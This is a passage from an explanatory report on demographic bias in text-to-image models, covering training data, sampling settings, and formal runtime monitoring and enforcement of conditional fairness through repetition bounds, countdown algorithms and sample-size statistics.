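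The averages exclude occupations whose majority gender changed between training and generation, because the formula doesn't give a meaningful result for a reversal. They therefore miss some of the largest shifts. For example, women made up 65% of the supervisors in the training images but between 5% and 18% of those that SD 1.4 generated. Captions explain much of the average but may not explain cases like this one.

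### Why concepts differ within one model

The clearest evidence on why the same model depicts nurses and pilots so differently comes from its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of people in a collection of about 400 million captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, they compared women's share of the images whose captions contained the category's name with women's share of the images that SD 1.1 and 1.4 generated for it.

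A linear fit to the training share explained 64% of the variation between categories in SD 1.1 and 63% in SD 1.4, and more flexible curves added only one to three percentage points. Both models were trained on parts of a larger collection from the same project, so the data analyzed only approximately match their training data. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations could explain some of the remaining variation. If "surgeon" often appears next to a word that is common in captions of men, the model may associate surgeons with men more strongly than the pictures of surgeons would justify.

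Occupations also seem to produce unusually extreme gender skew. In their audit of five newer models, Girrbach and colleagues found that most occupations produced almost only men and a smaller number almost only women. For prompts that paired a person with an object, such as a pillow or a ring, the share of women clustered around 40%, with few prompts near either extreme. The skew in a model's images of occupations is therefore a poor guide to the skew in its other images.

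A network's design may add to the skew in its training data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) compares image generation to a vote among similar training examples. A minority wins about as often as it appears if only the nearest example counts, but the majority wins almost every time if many examples vote. The paper argues that deeper networks, which compress a picture into more abstract summaries, merge more examples in this way.

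To test this, they trained models of different depths on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 58.3% of them of women. A model with two encoding blocks, the stages that do the compressing, generated 59.7% women, and one with six generated 71.2%. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one generated 59.2%, so the increase seems to come from depth rather than size.

These models took no prompts, so the experiment measures an overall share, not one for each occupation. In a simple simulation by Hakemi and colleagues, however, merging left an even split almost unchanged and made uneven splits more uneven. If the same happens within each concept, depth would widen the gap between nurses and pilots and leave balanced concepts almost unchanged. The result is also hard to apply to SD 3 Medium, which has a different type of network.

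A trained model's gender ratio for a concept can change with the sampling settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted SD 2.1 with "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of denoising steps. As the number of steps increased, men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. An automatic measure of image quality soon stopped improving, but the skew kept growing. The researchers suspect that the numerical errors from using few steps occasionally push an image away from the most typical result.

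In smaller models that they trained themselves, stronger guidance also increased the skew. The output was less skewed than the training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed than the training data with strong guidance. Gupta and Brown ran all four versions of Stable Diffusion with 30 steps and the same guidance strength, so the versions might rank differently at other settings.

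## Conditional fairness as a formal specification

Unlike an audit, which covers a fixed batch of images, a public service keeps generating new ones, so its operator needs a rule that a program can check after each image. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed such a rule in *Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs*. They posted a first version in April 2024 and presented the paper at a 2025 conference on runtime verification, the branch of computer science in which a program monitors a running system and checks its behaviour against a precise requirement.

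Their requirement, like the conditional share, applies to one concept at a time. Cheng and colleagues argue that this suits a system that can depict almost anything, unlike a program built for a single task.

### Labelling and filtering the pictures

The definition starts from an endless sequence of images, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, which contains everything the service generates for all its users, in order. Two functions label each image: $C(x)$ is the concept that image $x$ depicts, and $A(x)$ is the attribute value it shows, numbered from 1 to $K$, where $K$ is the number of values (2 for men and women). Either function can also return 0, for instance if the image shows no person. Cheng and colleagues call both concept grouping functions.

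An evaluator chooses a concept $c$ and removes every image with a different concept label, leaving the sequence of relevant images $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ If a service generates images of a cook, a business leader, a cat and another business leader, the sequence for "business leader" consists of the second and fourth images. Images of cooks and cats do not affect the fairness verdict for "business leader", no matter how many of them users request.

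*Eventual appearance* is the weaker of two requirements on these images:

$$\forall a \in \{1,\dots,K\}\;\; \exists m \ge 1:\; A(y_m)=a$$

In words, every attribute value eventually appears. A generator that drew one woman in every million business leaders would satisfy this requirement. Observers could also never detect a violation, because the next image might show a woman no matter how many men came before.

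*Bounded repetition* adds a deadline. For each attribute value $a$ the operator sets a number $\beta_a$, the repetition bound:

$$\forall a \in \{1,\dots,K\}\;\; \forall i \ge 1\;\; \exists m \in \{i,\dots,i+\beta_a-1\}:\; A(y_m)=a$$

Any $\beta_a$ consecutive relevant images must include at least one that shows $a$. With a bound of 5 for both genders, the service may show at most four male business leaders in a row and at most four female ones. A violation is visible as soon as it happens. Cheng and colleagues write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually or within a given number of steps.

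A real record is finite, so the specification needs a rule for what happens at its end. Suppose the bound is 6, the record contains 11 relevant images, and the eighth shows the last woman. The next woman is due by the fourteenth image. Cheng and colleagues, whose own example uses yellow circles instead of women, count such a sequence as fair because the next woman could still appear in time. They also require the record to be longer than the bound, since otherwise a record of one or two images could pass without providing any evidence of fairness. They measure unfairness by the smallest bound a finished record satisfies, which is one more than its longest run of images without the value in question.

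### What a bound guarantees

If the same bound $\beta$ applies to every attribute value, each value makes up at least $1/\beta$ of the relevant images in the long run. The most common value can have whatever the other $K-1$ values leave over, which is at most $1-(K-1)/\beta$. Subtracting the smallest share from the largest gives the limit in the paper's first lemma:

$$\text{largest possible difference between two shares} = 1-\frac{K}{\beta}$$

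With two genders and a bound of 5, the difference between their shares can be as large as 1 − 2/5, or 60 percentage points. A service that repeatedly draws four men and then one woman satisfies the bound, although 80% of its pictures show men. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bound of 50 for four demographic groups of business leaders. This allows one group to make up 94% of the pictures and each of the others 2%.

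A tighter bound keeps the shares of men and women closer, but a generator that chooses each gender by tossing a fair coin breaks it sooner. Suppose an operator wants the shares to differ by no more than 10 points, a 55 to 45 split. The only bound that guarantees this is 2, which forces the service to alternate strictly between men and women. The coin-tossing generator would break that bound almost at once. The last column of the table gives the average number of relevant images before such a generator breaks each bound, which is $2^\beta-1$.

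| Bound for both genders | Most uneven split allowed | Images before a fair coin breaks the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50:50 | 3 |
| 3 | 67:33 | 7 |
| 5 | 80:20 | 31 |
| 10 | 90:10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 95:5 | 1,048,575 |

A bound tight enough to nearly guarantee equal shares will be broken by a perfectly balanced random generator within a few pictures. A bound that such a generator would normally satisfy for years is loose enough to permit a heavy skew. Over an endless sequence, the generator eventually breaks every bound, as a fair coin would. Image generators start from random noise and behave much more like coins than like fixed schedules, so hardly any of them strictly satisfy bounded repetition unless another program intervenes when a deadline approaches.

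The splits in the table are worst cases, which require women to appear at regular intervals. A generator that drew women at random 20% of the time would break a bound of 20 after about 430 relevant images on average, compared with about a million for a balanced one. For generators that draw at random, a broken bound is therefore good evidence of a skew, though an unbroken one guarantees little. Regular intervals are still plausible, because a program that waits until the deadline and then requests a picture of a woman would produce nearly the worst-case pattern.

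### The concept comes from the picture

The function $C$ takes the image as input, so whether a picture counts as one of a poor person depends on what it shows, not on the prompt. Most of the audits in the earlier sections instead rely on the prompt, and treat every usable picture generated from "a photo of a nurse" as a picture of a nurse.

Identifying the concept from the image rather than the prompt means also counting depictions that nobody requested. If a user requests "a city street in winter" and the generator adds a man begging on the pavement, that image can count towards "poor person". An audit based on prompts would miss it, even though a generator that puts only men in such scenes may affect people's idea of poverty as much as one that draws only men when asked for a poor person.

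The filter also removes pictures that don't show what the prompt asked for, such as the buildings that one model in Hammad and Sowah's audit generated for "an Architect". Labels taken from the picture might also help with an ambiguous word such as "cleaner", since the surroundings often make clear which job the picture shows.

But the labeller may decide partly by gender. A labeller that has learned to associate housekeepers with women could label a woman with a mop as a housekeeper and a man with the same mop as a janitor. The measured gender shares would then be extremely skewed for both jobs, regardless of what the generator produced.

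A smaller error of the same kind can distort a balanced result. Suppose a generator produces 50 men and 50 women for the prompt "a business leader", and the labeller recognises 90% of the men as business leaders but only 60% of the women, perhaps because more of the men wear suits. The filtered sequence contains 45 men and 30 women, so women's share falls from 50% to 40%. If the generator instead draws male executives in boardrooms and female ones at kitchen tables, a strict labeller discards the women and the service looks unfair to them, arguably with good reason.

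The program that Cheng and colleagues built to enforce the requirement departs from the definition here. It has to decide whether to intervene before the picture exists, so it uses a language model to classify whether the prompt concerns the concept. This can give a different result from the definition. For example, the model may classify a request for "people queuing at a soup kitchen" as unrelated to "poor person", and the program would then ignore a picture that counts under the definition.

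### Neutral prompts and the generator's own fairness

Both requirements apply to a sequence of pictures, whether the generator or its users are responsible for the mix. If a generator draws only male business leaders by default, the sequence can still satisfy a loose bound when enough users ask for "a female business leader". A generator with no skew will also produce an unfair sequence if every user asks for men.

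For this reason Cheng and colleagues define a second level, the *inherent fairness* of a generator, which counts only what happens with neutral prompts. "Generate an image of a poor person" is neutral with respect to gender, and "Generate an image of an economically disadvantaged young lady" is not. Let $p_i$ be the prompt that produced the relevant image $y_i$. A generator is inherently fair, in the version with eventual appearance, if every sequence it produces satisfies

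$$\big(\forall i \ge 1:\; p_i \text{ is neutral}\big)\;\rightarrow\;\big(\forall a \in \{1,\dots,K\}\;\; \exists m \ge 1:\; A(y_m)=a\big)$$

In words, if none of the prompts for the relevant images specified the attribute, every value of the attribute must eventually appear. The version with bounded repetition requires every value to appear within the deadline instead. For a random generator, "every sequence" can only mean that the condition holds with probability one, because the generator could in principle produce the same value forever.

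The trouble lies in what counts as neutral. With $G(p)$ for the image that the generator produces from prompt $p$, the paper's sixth definition calls a prompt biased, the opposite of neutral, if

$$\exists a \in \{1,\dots,K\}:\; A(G(p))=a$$

As Cheng and colleagues explain the formula, a prompt is biased if the resulting image *always* shows one particular value. This fits the young lady, since a working generator will draw a woman every time. But it also fits any concept that the generator always draws the same way, perhaps including Stable Diffusion XL's firefighters, among whom AlDahoul and colleagues found no women. If the model really never draws a female firefighter, "a photo of a firefighter" is a biased prompt and is exempt from the requirement. The model's pilots included a few women, so they are not exempt and would almost immediately break a bound of 50. If the model drew no female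 pilots at all, its pilots would be exempt too.

When one prompt is repeated forever and there are only two genders, every generator satisfies eventual appearance. If the generator always draws the same gender, the prompt is biased and the requirement doesn't apply. If it sometimes draws each, both will appear eventually and the requirement holds. The definition can rule out a generator only when there are at least three attribute values, because the generator can then vary its pictures and still leave a group out.

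According to a footnote in the paper, one could relax "always" to a probabilistic guarantee. That would widen the gap, because if a prompt counted as biased once 99% of its images showed the same value, Stable Diffusion XL's pilots and nurses would also be exempt.

The implementation avoids these problems by using a language model to classify whether the prompt specifies the attribute. "A photo of a firefighter" doesn't mention gender, so a competent language model should classify it as neutral regardless of what the image generator produces. The rest of the field also uses the term this way, and the formal definition could do the same by making neutrality a property of the prompt's wording. Some hard cases would remain, such as masculine German job titles, because speakers disagree about whether these include women. The language model could also reproduce the stereotype being tested and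 treat "nurse" as implying a woman.

### Combinations of attributes

A service can show women and men, and young and old people, without ever showing an old woman. Cheng and colleagues therefore extend eventual appearance to combinations of attributes. With two gender values and three age values (child, adult and elderly), all six combinations have to appear among the relevant images.

Adding attributes soon makes this impractical. Ten attributes with two values each have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, so even a perfectly varied sequence would need 1,024 pictures. The paper borrows a remedy from software testing, where engineers face the same explosion when they test combinations of settings. Under *all-pairs fairness*, every pair of attributes has to show every combination of its values:

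$$\forall r \ne s\;\; \forall a, b\;\; \exists m \ge 1:\; A_r(y_m)=a \,\wedge\, A_s(y_m)=b$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_s$ are two different attributes, and $a$ and $b$ range over their possible values. Ten binary attributes form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 combinations in total. One picture covers 45 of these, and six well-chosen pictures can cover all 180.

Balancing only pairs of attributes can leave some full combinations out. Suppose the attributes are gender, age (young or old) and skin tone (light or dark), and four pictures show a young light-skinned woman, an old dark-skinned woman, a young dark-skinned man and an old light-skinned man. Every combination of gender and age, of gender and skin tone, and of age and skin tone appears once, but half of the eight full combinations are missing, including the young dark-skinned woman. Similarly, an average across occupations can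 be balanced while an individual occupation is skewed. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the pairwise criterion approximate.

GLM-4, a system from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, failed to meet even this weaker standard. The researchers had it draw sequences of 80 pictures of a "successful person", asking each time for an image different from the previous ones. They tracked demographic group, gender, occupation and whether the person had a fuller figure, and the prompt hinted that all four should vary. Every sequence covered less than 40% of the required pairs. In all but one, coverage had largely stopped growing after about 25 pictures because the system kept drawing the same types, such as doctors.

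A score of 40% is less serious when the list of occupations is long. Twenty occupations and four demographic groups would already give 80 combinations, which a system could cover in 80 pictures only if it never repeated one. The early halt in new combinations is more informative than the score, because a system that varied its pictures at random would still have been producing new combinations at the fortieth and sixtieth pictures.

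### Business leaders and poor people

For the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues used neutral prompts to generate several sequences of at least 40 pictures with GLM-4 and with ChatGPT connected to DALL·E 3. Both systems are old now. They found the smallest repetition bound that each sequence satisfied.

For gender in pictures of a "successful business leader", the smallest bound was close to 5 in every sequence. For "poor person" it ranged from 13 to 20, because women appeared much less often. Each of these sequences therefore contained a run of 12 to 19 pictures without a woman.

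The results for demographic groups also differed between prompts. Every group on the researchers' list, including Native Americans, kept reappearing in the pictures of business leaders. For "poor person" and "overweight person", some sequences lacked at least one group, so they failed even the requirement that every group appear at least once in the available pictures.

The significance of a missing group depends on the target. If five groups had equal shares of 20%, a particular group would be absent from only about one in 7,500 sequences of 40 pictures, so its absence is hard to reconcile with equal shares. A group with a true share of 2% would be absent from 45% of such sequences, so if the target is a population with a few very small groups, one missing group is little evidence that the pictures fail to match it. Under eventual appearance, both cases count as unfair.

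The specification also does not account for what the concept implies about people. A woman who never sees a female business leader has an obvious complaint, but it is less clear who is wronged if a system rarely depicts women as poor or leaves an ethnic group out of its pictures of overweight people. Developers may have deliberately steered their systems away from linking some groups with poverty. Cheng and colleagues treat both kinds of absence as failures of fairness. This is defensible, since a charity that used such a system for a campaign would leave out poor women, but it is a value judgement built into the formulas as an assumption.

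### From the bound to a share of women

A smallest bound of 5 or 20 is hard to compare with the percentages in other audits. Coin-toss theory gives a rough conversion if each picture is an independent draw with the same chance of showing a woman. The figures that follow are estimates from this conversion and do not come from the experiment.

Long runs are more common in random sequences than most people expect. Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*, explains why with a simple count that can be applied to 40 pictures. If half of them show women, a run of men can begin after each of about 20 women. About ten of these women are followed by at least one man, five by at least two, two or three by at least three, and one by at least four. The longest run of men should therefore be about four, which makes the smallest bound about 5.

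Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, derived a more exact average for any share. If $p$ is the share of men and $n$ the number of pictures, their result gives, after adding one to turn the longest run into a bound,

$$\beta \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(n(1-p)\big)+0.577}{\ln(1/p)}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The table shows what this formula predicts for the women's bound. It includes a column for 80 pictures because the sequences had *at least* 40.

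| Share of women | Typical smallest bound in 40 pictures | Typical smallest bound in 80 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 11 |
| 20% | 12 | 16 |
| 15% | 15 | 19 |
| 10% | 19 | 26 |

The bound of about 5 for business leaders is roughly what a fair coin produces. If the bound must hold for both men and women, the expected value for a fair coin rises by one, to between 6 and 7, so the systems did at least as well as chance. For poor people, bounds between 13 and 20 suggest that about 10% to 20% of the pictures showed women, or roughly 15% to 25% if the sequences were closer to 80 pictures long.

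These figures are imprecise. Gordon and colleagues' variance formula implies that the smallest bound in a sequence typically differs from its average by about 2 if half the pictures show women and by about 6 if a fifth do. A single sequence with 30% women would reach a bound of 13 or more about one time in eight. With 50% women, only about one sequence in 270 would, so the skew towards men among the poor is real even if its size is uncertain. Longer sequences would help little because, as Schilling points out, the longest run is no more predictable in a million coin tosses than in a hundred. Counting the women in the same pictures would have given their share directly.

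The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, at least for the business leaders. The bounds Cheng and colleagues report for them vary less than independent draws should produce. A chat system can take its earlier pictures into account, and if it used them to avoid repetition, its runs would be shorter than those of independent draws with the same proportions. In the extreme case, a system that repeated a fixed cycle of four men and one woman would have a bound of 5 with only 20% women.

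Even so, the contrast between the two concepts is large enough to hold despite these doubts. The same systems met nearly the tightest bound that could be expected of a random process when they drew business leaders, but needed a bound about three times as loose when they drew poor people. A certificate of gender fairness based on images of business leaders would therefore have been wrong for images of poor people.

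### What a probabilistic version would need

Cheng and colleagues suggest a version based on average arrival for future work. If a woman appears in every second picture on average, women make up half of the pictures, whether they alternate with men or appear in clusters. A requirement on the average gap would therefore amount to a requirement on the conditional share, and would close the loophole that allows 80% men under a bound of 5.

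It would also introduce chance into the verdict, which requires several choices. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, work through these choices for sequences of coin tosses, which can stand for relevant images that show either a woman or a man. An operator first has to decide whether the requirement applies to the images already shown or to the generator's underlying probability of drawing a woman. A program can track the share of women among the images already shown with one running average. It can't observe the probability that the next image will show a woman, so it can only report an interval that probably contains that probability.

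The requirement then needs a target interval, such as 40% to 60% women, an acceptable probability of error and a horizon (the number of future pictures it covers). The error probability can apply to each moment separately or to the whole run. A *pointwise* guarantee of 95% means that the reported interval has a 95% probability of being correct at any given moment, though over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A *uniform* guarantee of 95% means that the interval has a 95% probability of being correct at every moment of the run. An operator who checks after each picture and acts on the first alarm needs the uniform guarantee, which makes the interval wider. After 40 pictures, the interval extends 21 percentage points to either side under the pointwise guarantee and 43 under the uniform one, according to the formulas that Cano and colleagues give for a coin whose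 bias never changes.

Real services change, and no method can handle every kind of change. Cano and colleagues prove that a program cannot estimate the share of heads in the infinite long run without some assumption about how the coin evolves. Their counterexample is a sequence that shows only tails up to some point and only heads afterwards, so until that point it is identical to a sequence that shows only tails forever. They also describe a process that occasionally switches between a coin with 90% heads and one with 10%. This process is balanced in the long run, but after a long stretch with either coin, a program that assumes a single fixed coin will report a skew with high confidence. An image service that alternated between two versions of its model could behave like this. A sound probabilistic requirement would therefore need an assumption about how quickly the generator's behaviour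 can shift, such as an upper limit on how long it takes to settle into its long-run pattern.

Averages react slowly. Cano and colleagues note that after $t$ pictures, one more picture can move the running share by at most $1/t$. If a service has shown 10,000 business leaders, half of them women, and then draws 500 men in a row after a faulty update, the share of women falls only to 47.6%, still well within a target of 40% to 60%. A repetition bound of 20 would have triggered an alarm at the twentieth man, and a balanced generator would trigger it by accident only about once in a million relevant pictures. The bound is therefore more useful alongside a requirement on shares than in place of one.

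## Enforcing conditional fairness while a service runs

Image generators sample largely at random, so they eventually break any repetition bound. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed a program, Algorithm 1 in their paper, that changes a user's prompt when a deadline is close. They aimed to interfere as little as possible. Dictating every picture in rotation, such as a child, an adult, an elderly person and then a child again, would be simpler but would override every neutral prompt.

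### One countdown for each attribute value

The operator chooses a concept, such as "business leader", and a bound β. For each attribute value, the program keeps a countdown of the relevant images within which that value still has to appear. All countdowns start at β. Each request then goes through four steps:

1. The program checks whether the prompt concerns the concept and is neutral. If not, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.
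2. The program checks the countdowns. If $k$ values have exactly $k$ images left, they need all of the next $k$ images, so the program picks one of these values at random and adds an instruction to show it. It tests the largest $k$ first.
3. The generator draws the picture.
4. A classifier labels the picture. The countdown for the value shown returns to β, and all the others drop by one.

In one demonstration with a bound of 3, the program added "The person has a strong male looking" to a neutral prompt, and the fourth picture showed a man.

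The business leader example uses four demographic groups and a bound of 50. Suppose the generator draws only Asian business leaders unless the prompt specifies another group. The table shows the countdowns after each picture.

| Pictures so far | Latest picture | Asian | White | African American | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | Asian | 50 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
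| 47 | Asian | 50 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 48 | White, on instruction | 49 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 49 | Latino, on instruction | 48 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | African American, on instruction | 47 | 48 | 50 | 49 |

After 47 pictures, three pictures are left for three groups. If the program waited for one more picture, only two would be left and one group would miss its deadline.

If the generator's default output stays the same, the program leaves the next 47 prompts unchanged and then adds three more instructions. Every 50 pictures therefore contain 47 Asian business leaders and one from each other group. This 94% share is the worst case that a bound of 50 allows, and the program reaches it because it waits as long as possible before adding instructions.

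The bound also applies to the service's whole output rather than to what any one user sees. In this example, a user who receives four consecutive pictures from the sequence has an 88% chance of seeing only Asian business leaders. With a bound this loose, a separate countdown for each user would change nothing until that user's 48th picture.

For a generator that is skewed but not completely one-sided, the effect depends on how often it draws the rarer group anyway. Suppose it shows women in a share $q$ of its pictures, independently each time, and the program adds an instruction only when a woman is due in the very next picture. The average number of pictures per woman is then $1+(1-q)+\dots+(1-q)^{\beta-1}$, so the share of women becomes

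$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)^{\beta}}$$

This ignores the men's deadline, which hardly matters when women are rare. The table applies the formula to a generator that never draws women and to one that draws them 15% of the time. The 15% rate is within the range that the results for "poor person" suggested.

| Bound | Women, if the generator draws none | Women, if it draws 15% | Prompts changed, if it draws 15% |
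|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 0.7% |

A bound of 20 would end the longest runs of men but barely change the share of women among poor people. Even a bound of 5 would leave that share far below half.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The program meets its deadlines only if it recognises the relevant prompts, the classifier labels the pictures correctly and the generator follows the added instruction. All three steps are likely to be less reliable for some concepts than for others, so protection can vary widely between concepts even when the bound is the same.

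The program can easily miss prompts that only imply poverty, such as the one about a soup kitchen, whereas users who want a business leader often write "CEO" or "executive". If it recognises only half of the relevant requests, its countdowns run at half speed, and a bound of 50 allows an average of about 100 relevant pictures between appearances. There is no upper limit on a single gap, because any number of unrecognised requests could arrive in a row.

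Whether a prompt is neutral can also depend on the conversation. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user asking for another image the same as the previous one. The request doesn't mention gender, but the earlier picture determines it. A program that checks only the latest request might turn the hero of a picture book into a woman halfway through the story. This problem is more likely with fictional characters than with stock photographs, where users rarely need the same person twice.

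Users can also force the program to miss a deadline. If a woman is due in the next picture of a business leader and the next user asks for "a male CEO", the program must either override the request or miss the deadline. The operator could leave such pictures out of the countdown, but the guarantee would then cover only pictures from prompts that don't specify a gender.

A similar conflict arises when one prompt involves two concepts. If the countdowns for "nurse" require a man and those for "poor person" require a woman, no portrait of a poor nurse can satisfy both. The algorithm handles one concept at a time and has no rule for this case. It also does nothing for concepts that the operator hasn't listed.

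Labelling errors matter most when they reset a countdown wrongly. DeepFace, the classifier in Gupta and Brown's audit, apparently mistook many female nurses for men. Suppose a generator draws only female nurses and the classifier labels 35% of them as men. With a bound of 20, the program would request a male nurse only about once in 10,000 pictures, because a mislabelled woman would nearly always reset the countdown before it ran out. The same classifier would not cause this problem for programmers, since almost all the generated ones look male. Overlooking a man is less serious, because the program then adds an unnecessary instruction but the deadline still holds.

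Some pictures have no usable label. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues removed pictures in which they couldn't recognise the person's gender or that showed several people, but a live service can't remove a picture that a user has already seen. If a female firefighter is due and the generator draws a figure in a helmet and mask, no one can tell whether the service met the deadline. This problem should be rarer for nurses and business leaders, who seldom cover their faces this way.

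The generator may also fail to follow the instruction, much as GLM-4 failed to follow the hint to vary its pictures of a "successful person". A direct request for a woman is easier to follow than such a hint, but it is probably least reliable for concepts with few women in the training pictures, where it is also most needed. If about one intervention in ten fails, the program could reduce failures to one in a thousand by checking each picture before showing it and making up to three independent attempts. But retrying doesn't help if the model can't draw the combination at all, and the check is only as accurate as the classifier.

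Refusals are harder to handle. GLM-4 stopped producing pictures in one sequence for "successful person", and a safety filter might well reject a request for a poor person of a named ethnic group while accepting the same addition for a business leader. If only finished pictures count, the countdown stays at 1 and the program adds the same instruction to the next neutral prompt, which the filter rejects again. The service would then meet its bound only because it no longer produced pictures of poor people for neutral prompts.

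### Different bounds for different groups

An operator who wants the images to match a population's makeup would set a different bound for each group, since a group with a target share of 5% needs a looser bound than one with 50%. The definition of bounded repetition allows this, but an early version of Algorithm 1 starts every countdown at the same β, and its rule in step 2 can fail when the bounds differ.

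Take four groups with bounds of 10, 7, 7 and 6, and suppose the first five pictures all show group 1.

| Pictures so far | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

After four pictures, the rule does not apply, because it requires three groups with exactly three pictures left, two with exactly two, or one with exactly one. After five pictures, groups 2 and 3 have exactly two left, so the program requests one of them for the sixth picture. Group 4 then misses its deadline, because the sixth picture was its last chance.

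Testing the smallest $k$ first would not solve the problem, because after five pictures, three groups have to appear in the next two. Group 4 would get the sixth picture, but groups 2 and 3 would both need the seventh.

The fix is for the program to start requesting groups as soon as $k$ groups have $k$ *or fewer* pictures left before their deadlines, taking the earliest deadline first. After four pictures, three groups have three or fewer left, so the program requests group 4 for the fifth picture and groups 2 and 3 for the sixth and seventh, and all three appear in time.

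If the labels are correct and the generator always produces the requested group, the repaired rule meets every deadline as long as no bound is smaller than the number of groups. For every $k$, the rule ensures that at most $k$ groups are due within the next $k$ pictures, so each group can appear on time. Some tighter bounds are impossible for any rule to meet. If group 1 has a bound of 2 and group 2 a bound of 3, a third group can never appear, because its picture would need group 1 immediately before and after it, and those three pictures would not include group 2.

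Equal bounds don't have this problem if they are at least as large as the number of groups. Only groups that haven't appeared yet can then share a countdown, and every group that has appeared has more time left than those groups. The original rule therefore detects the most urgent groups in time. Once every group has appeared, no two countdowns are equal, so at most one group at a time has to appear in the next picture.

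### Deadlines and estimated shares

In most other research on fairness in running systems, the requirement is a share or a probability. Cano and colleagues distinguish monitors, which only observe, from enforcers, which intervene. In their model of coin tosses, an enforcer can change the coin before the toss or overwrite the result afterwards. For an image service, adding text to a prompt corresponds to changing the coin, and replacing a finished picture with another corresponds to overwriting the result.

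The simplest enforcer compares the running share of women with a target. If the share is at or below the target, the next picture must show a woman; otherwise, it must show a man. This keeps the share within $1/t$ of the target after $t$ pictures, but it determines the gender shown in every picture. Other enforcers check the share only at the end of each window of, for example, 50 pictures, which leaves the generator more freedom between checks.

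Suppose the target is 40% to 60% women in each window of 50 pictures of poor people, and the generator draws 15% women without intervention. An enforcer that changes as few prompts as possible can leave them all unchanged until 30 men have appeared, which takes about 35 pictures on average. It then has to request women for the remaining 15 or so. The window meets the target with 40% women, but users early in the window saw mostly men and users at the end saw only women. A repetition bound of 5 would rule out this pattern because it applies to every stretch of five pictures. But the earlier table shows that enforcing that bound would leave women at about 27%, well short of the target.

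Cano and colleagues also propose an enforcer that intervenes only when the probability of finishing the window within the target falls below a chosen level. A balanced generator would then need very few interventions. But calculating that probability requires knowing what share of women the generator draws without intervention. This share differs between concepts and can change with a new version of the model, so the operator would need an up-to-date estimate for every concept. Cheng and colleagues' countdowns need no estimate and work the same whether the generator draws women 1% or 50% of the time. They are therefore attractive for a concept that nobody has measured, as long as the generator follows the enforcer's instructions.

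A monitor can reveal what the countdowns miss. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *FairMon* (2026), describe a tool that calculates conditional probabilities from a stream of decisions and warns when they break a rule. It does not intervene. Their examples come from criminal justice and content moderation, but the same kind of rule would suit an image service. For instance, an operator could request a warning whenever

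$$\left|\,p(\text{woman}\mid\text{business leader})-0.5\,\right|>0.1$$

A rule like this for each demographic group would flag the service whose pictures of business leaders show Asian people 94% of the time, even though that service always satisfies its bound of 50. But the monitor could not guarantee anything about the next 50 pictures, and it would report a problem only after users had seen it.

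The tool can calculate a share over the whole history or over a recent period, and the choice affects what an operator notices. Baumeister and colleagues used daily figures to examine moderation decisions in the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but came close to 100% at weekends. A single monthly figure for German would have hidden this pattern, and combining the three languages would also have hidden the differences between them. In an image service, a short period can reveal a faulty update quickly. However, an hour with thousands of images of business leaders might include only three of beekeepers, which may be too few to calculate a reliable share.

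To avoid drawing conclusions from a handful of cases, the tool can start from an assumed share, called a prior, and let the data gradually outweigh it. One of its example specifications, for a US system that predicts reoffending, starts each group's count as if there had already been 100 cases, 50 of them positive. If the same prior were applied to images, 6 women in 40 pictures would count as (6 + 50) / (40 + 100), or 40%, instead of 15%. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points around an even split, the monitor would not issue a warning. If the observed share were 35%, it would need about 200 pictures before it issued one. A popular concept might reach that number within minutes, but for a rare one the assumed 50% could determine the result for months.

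## What can be measured for one concept, and how precisely

An auditor must generate a sample of images to estimate what share of the beekeepers a model depicts are women. The estimate can differ from the true conditional share by chance, since another sample would contain different people, or because some labels are wrong. Chance errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, but for a single occupation they can be larger than the skew itself.

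### Images per occupation

If every image is an independent draw, the 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured in $n$ images is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest near an even split, where it takes the values in the table.

| Images per occupation | Margin (points either way) | Images for 150 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 15,000 |
| 385 | 5 | 57,750 |
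| 9,604 | 1 | 1,440,600 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. With 20 images, a result of 50% women is compatible with any true share between about 28% and 72%. Occupations where one gender dominates need fewer images for the same margin, since a share of 5% measured in 100 images has a margin of about 4 percentage points. A model that draws women 14% of the time would still produce 20 men in a row about one time in 20, so a small batch without women doesn't mean the model never draws them.

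Comparing two models takes more images than measuring one, because both shares have sampling error. With 100 images from each model and shares near 50%, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 14 percentage points.

Scores for a whole benchmark are much more stable than scores for one concept. In *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social biases that covers eight models, scores based on one image per prompt differed by only about 1% from scores based on eight. One image per prompt can therefore be enough to rank models, but it isn't enough to measure a single occupation, such as beekeeper. One image for each of 150 occupations gives the overall share of women to within 8 percentage points, but the measured share for each occupation can only be 0% or 100%.

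### False alarms among many occupations

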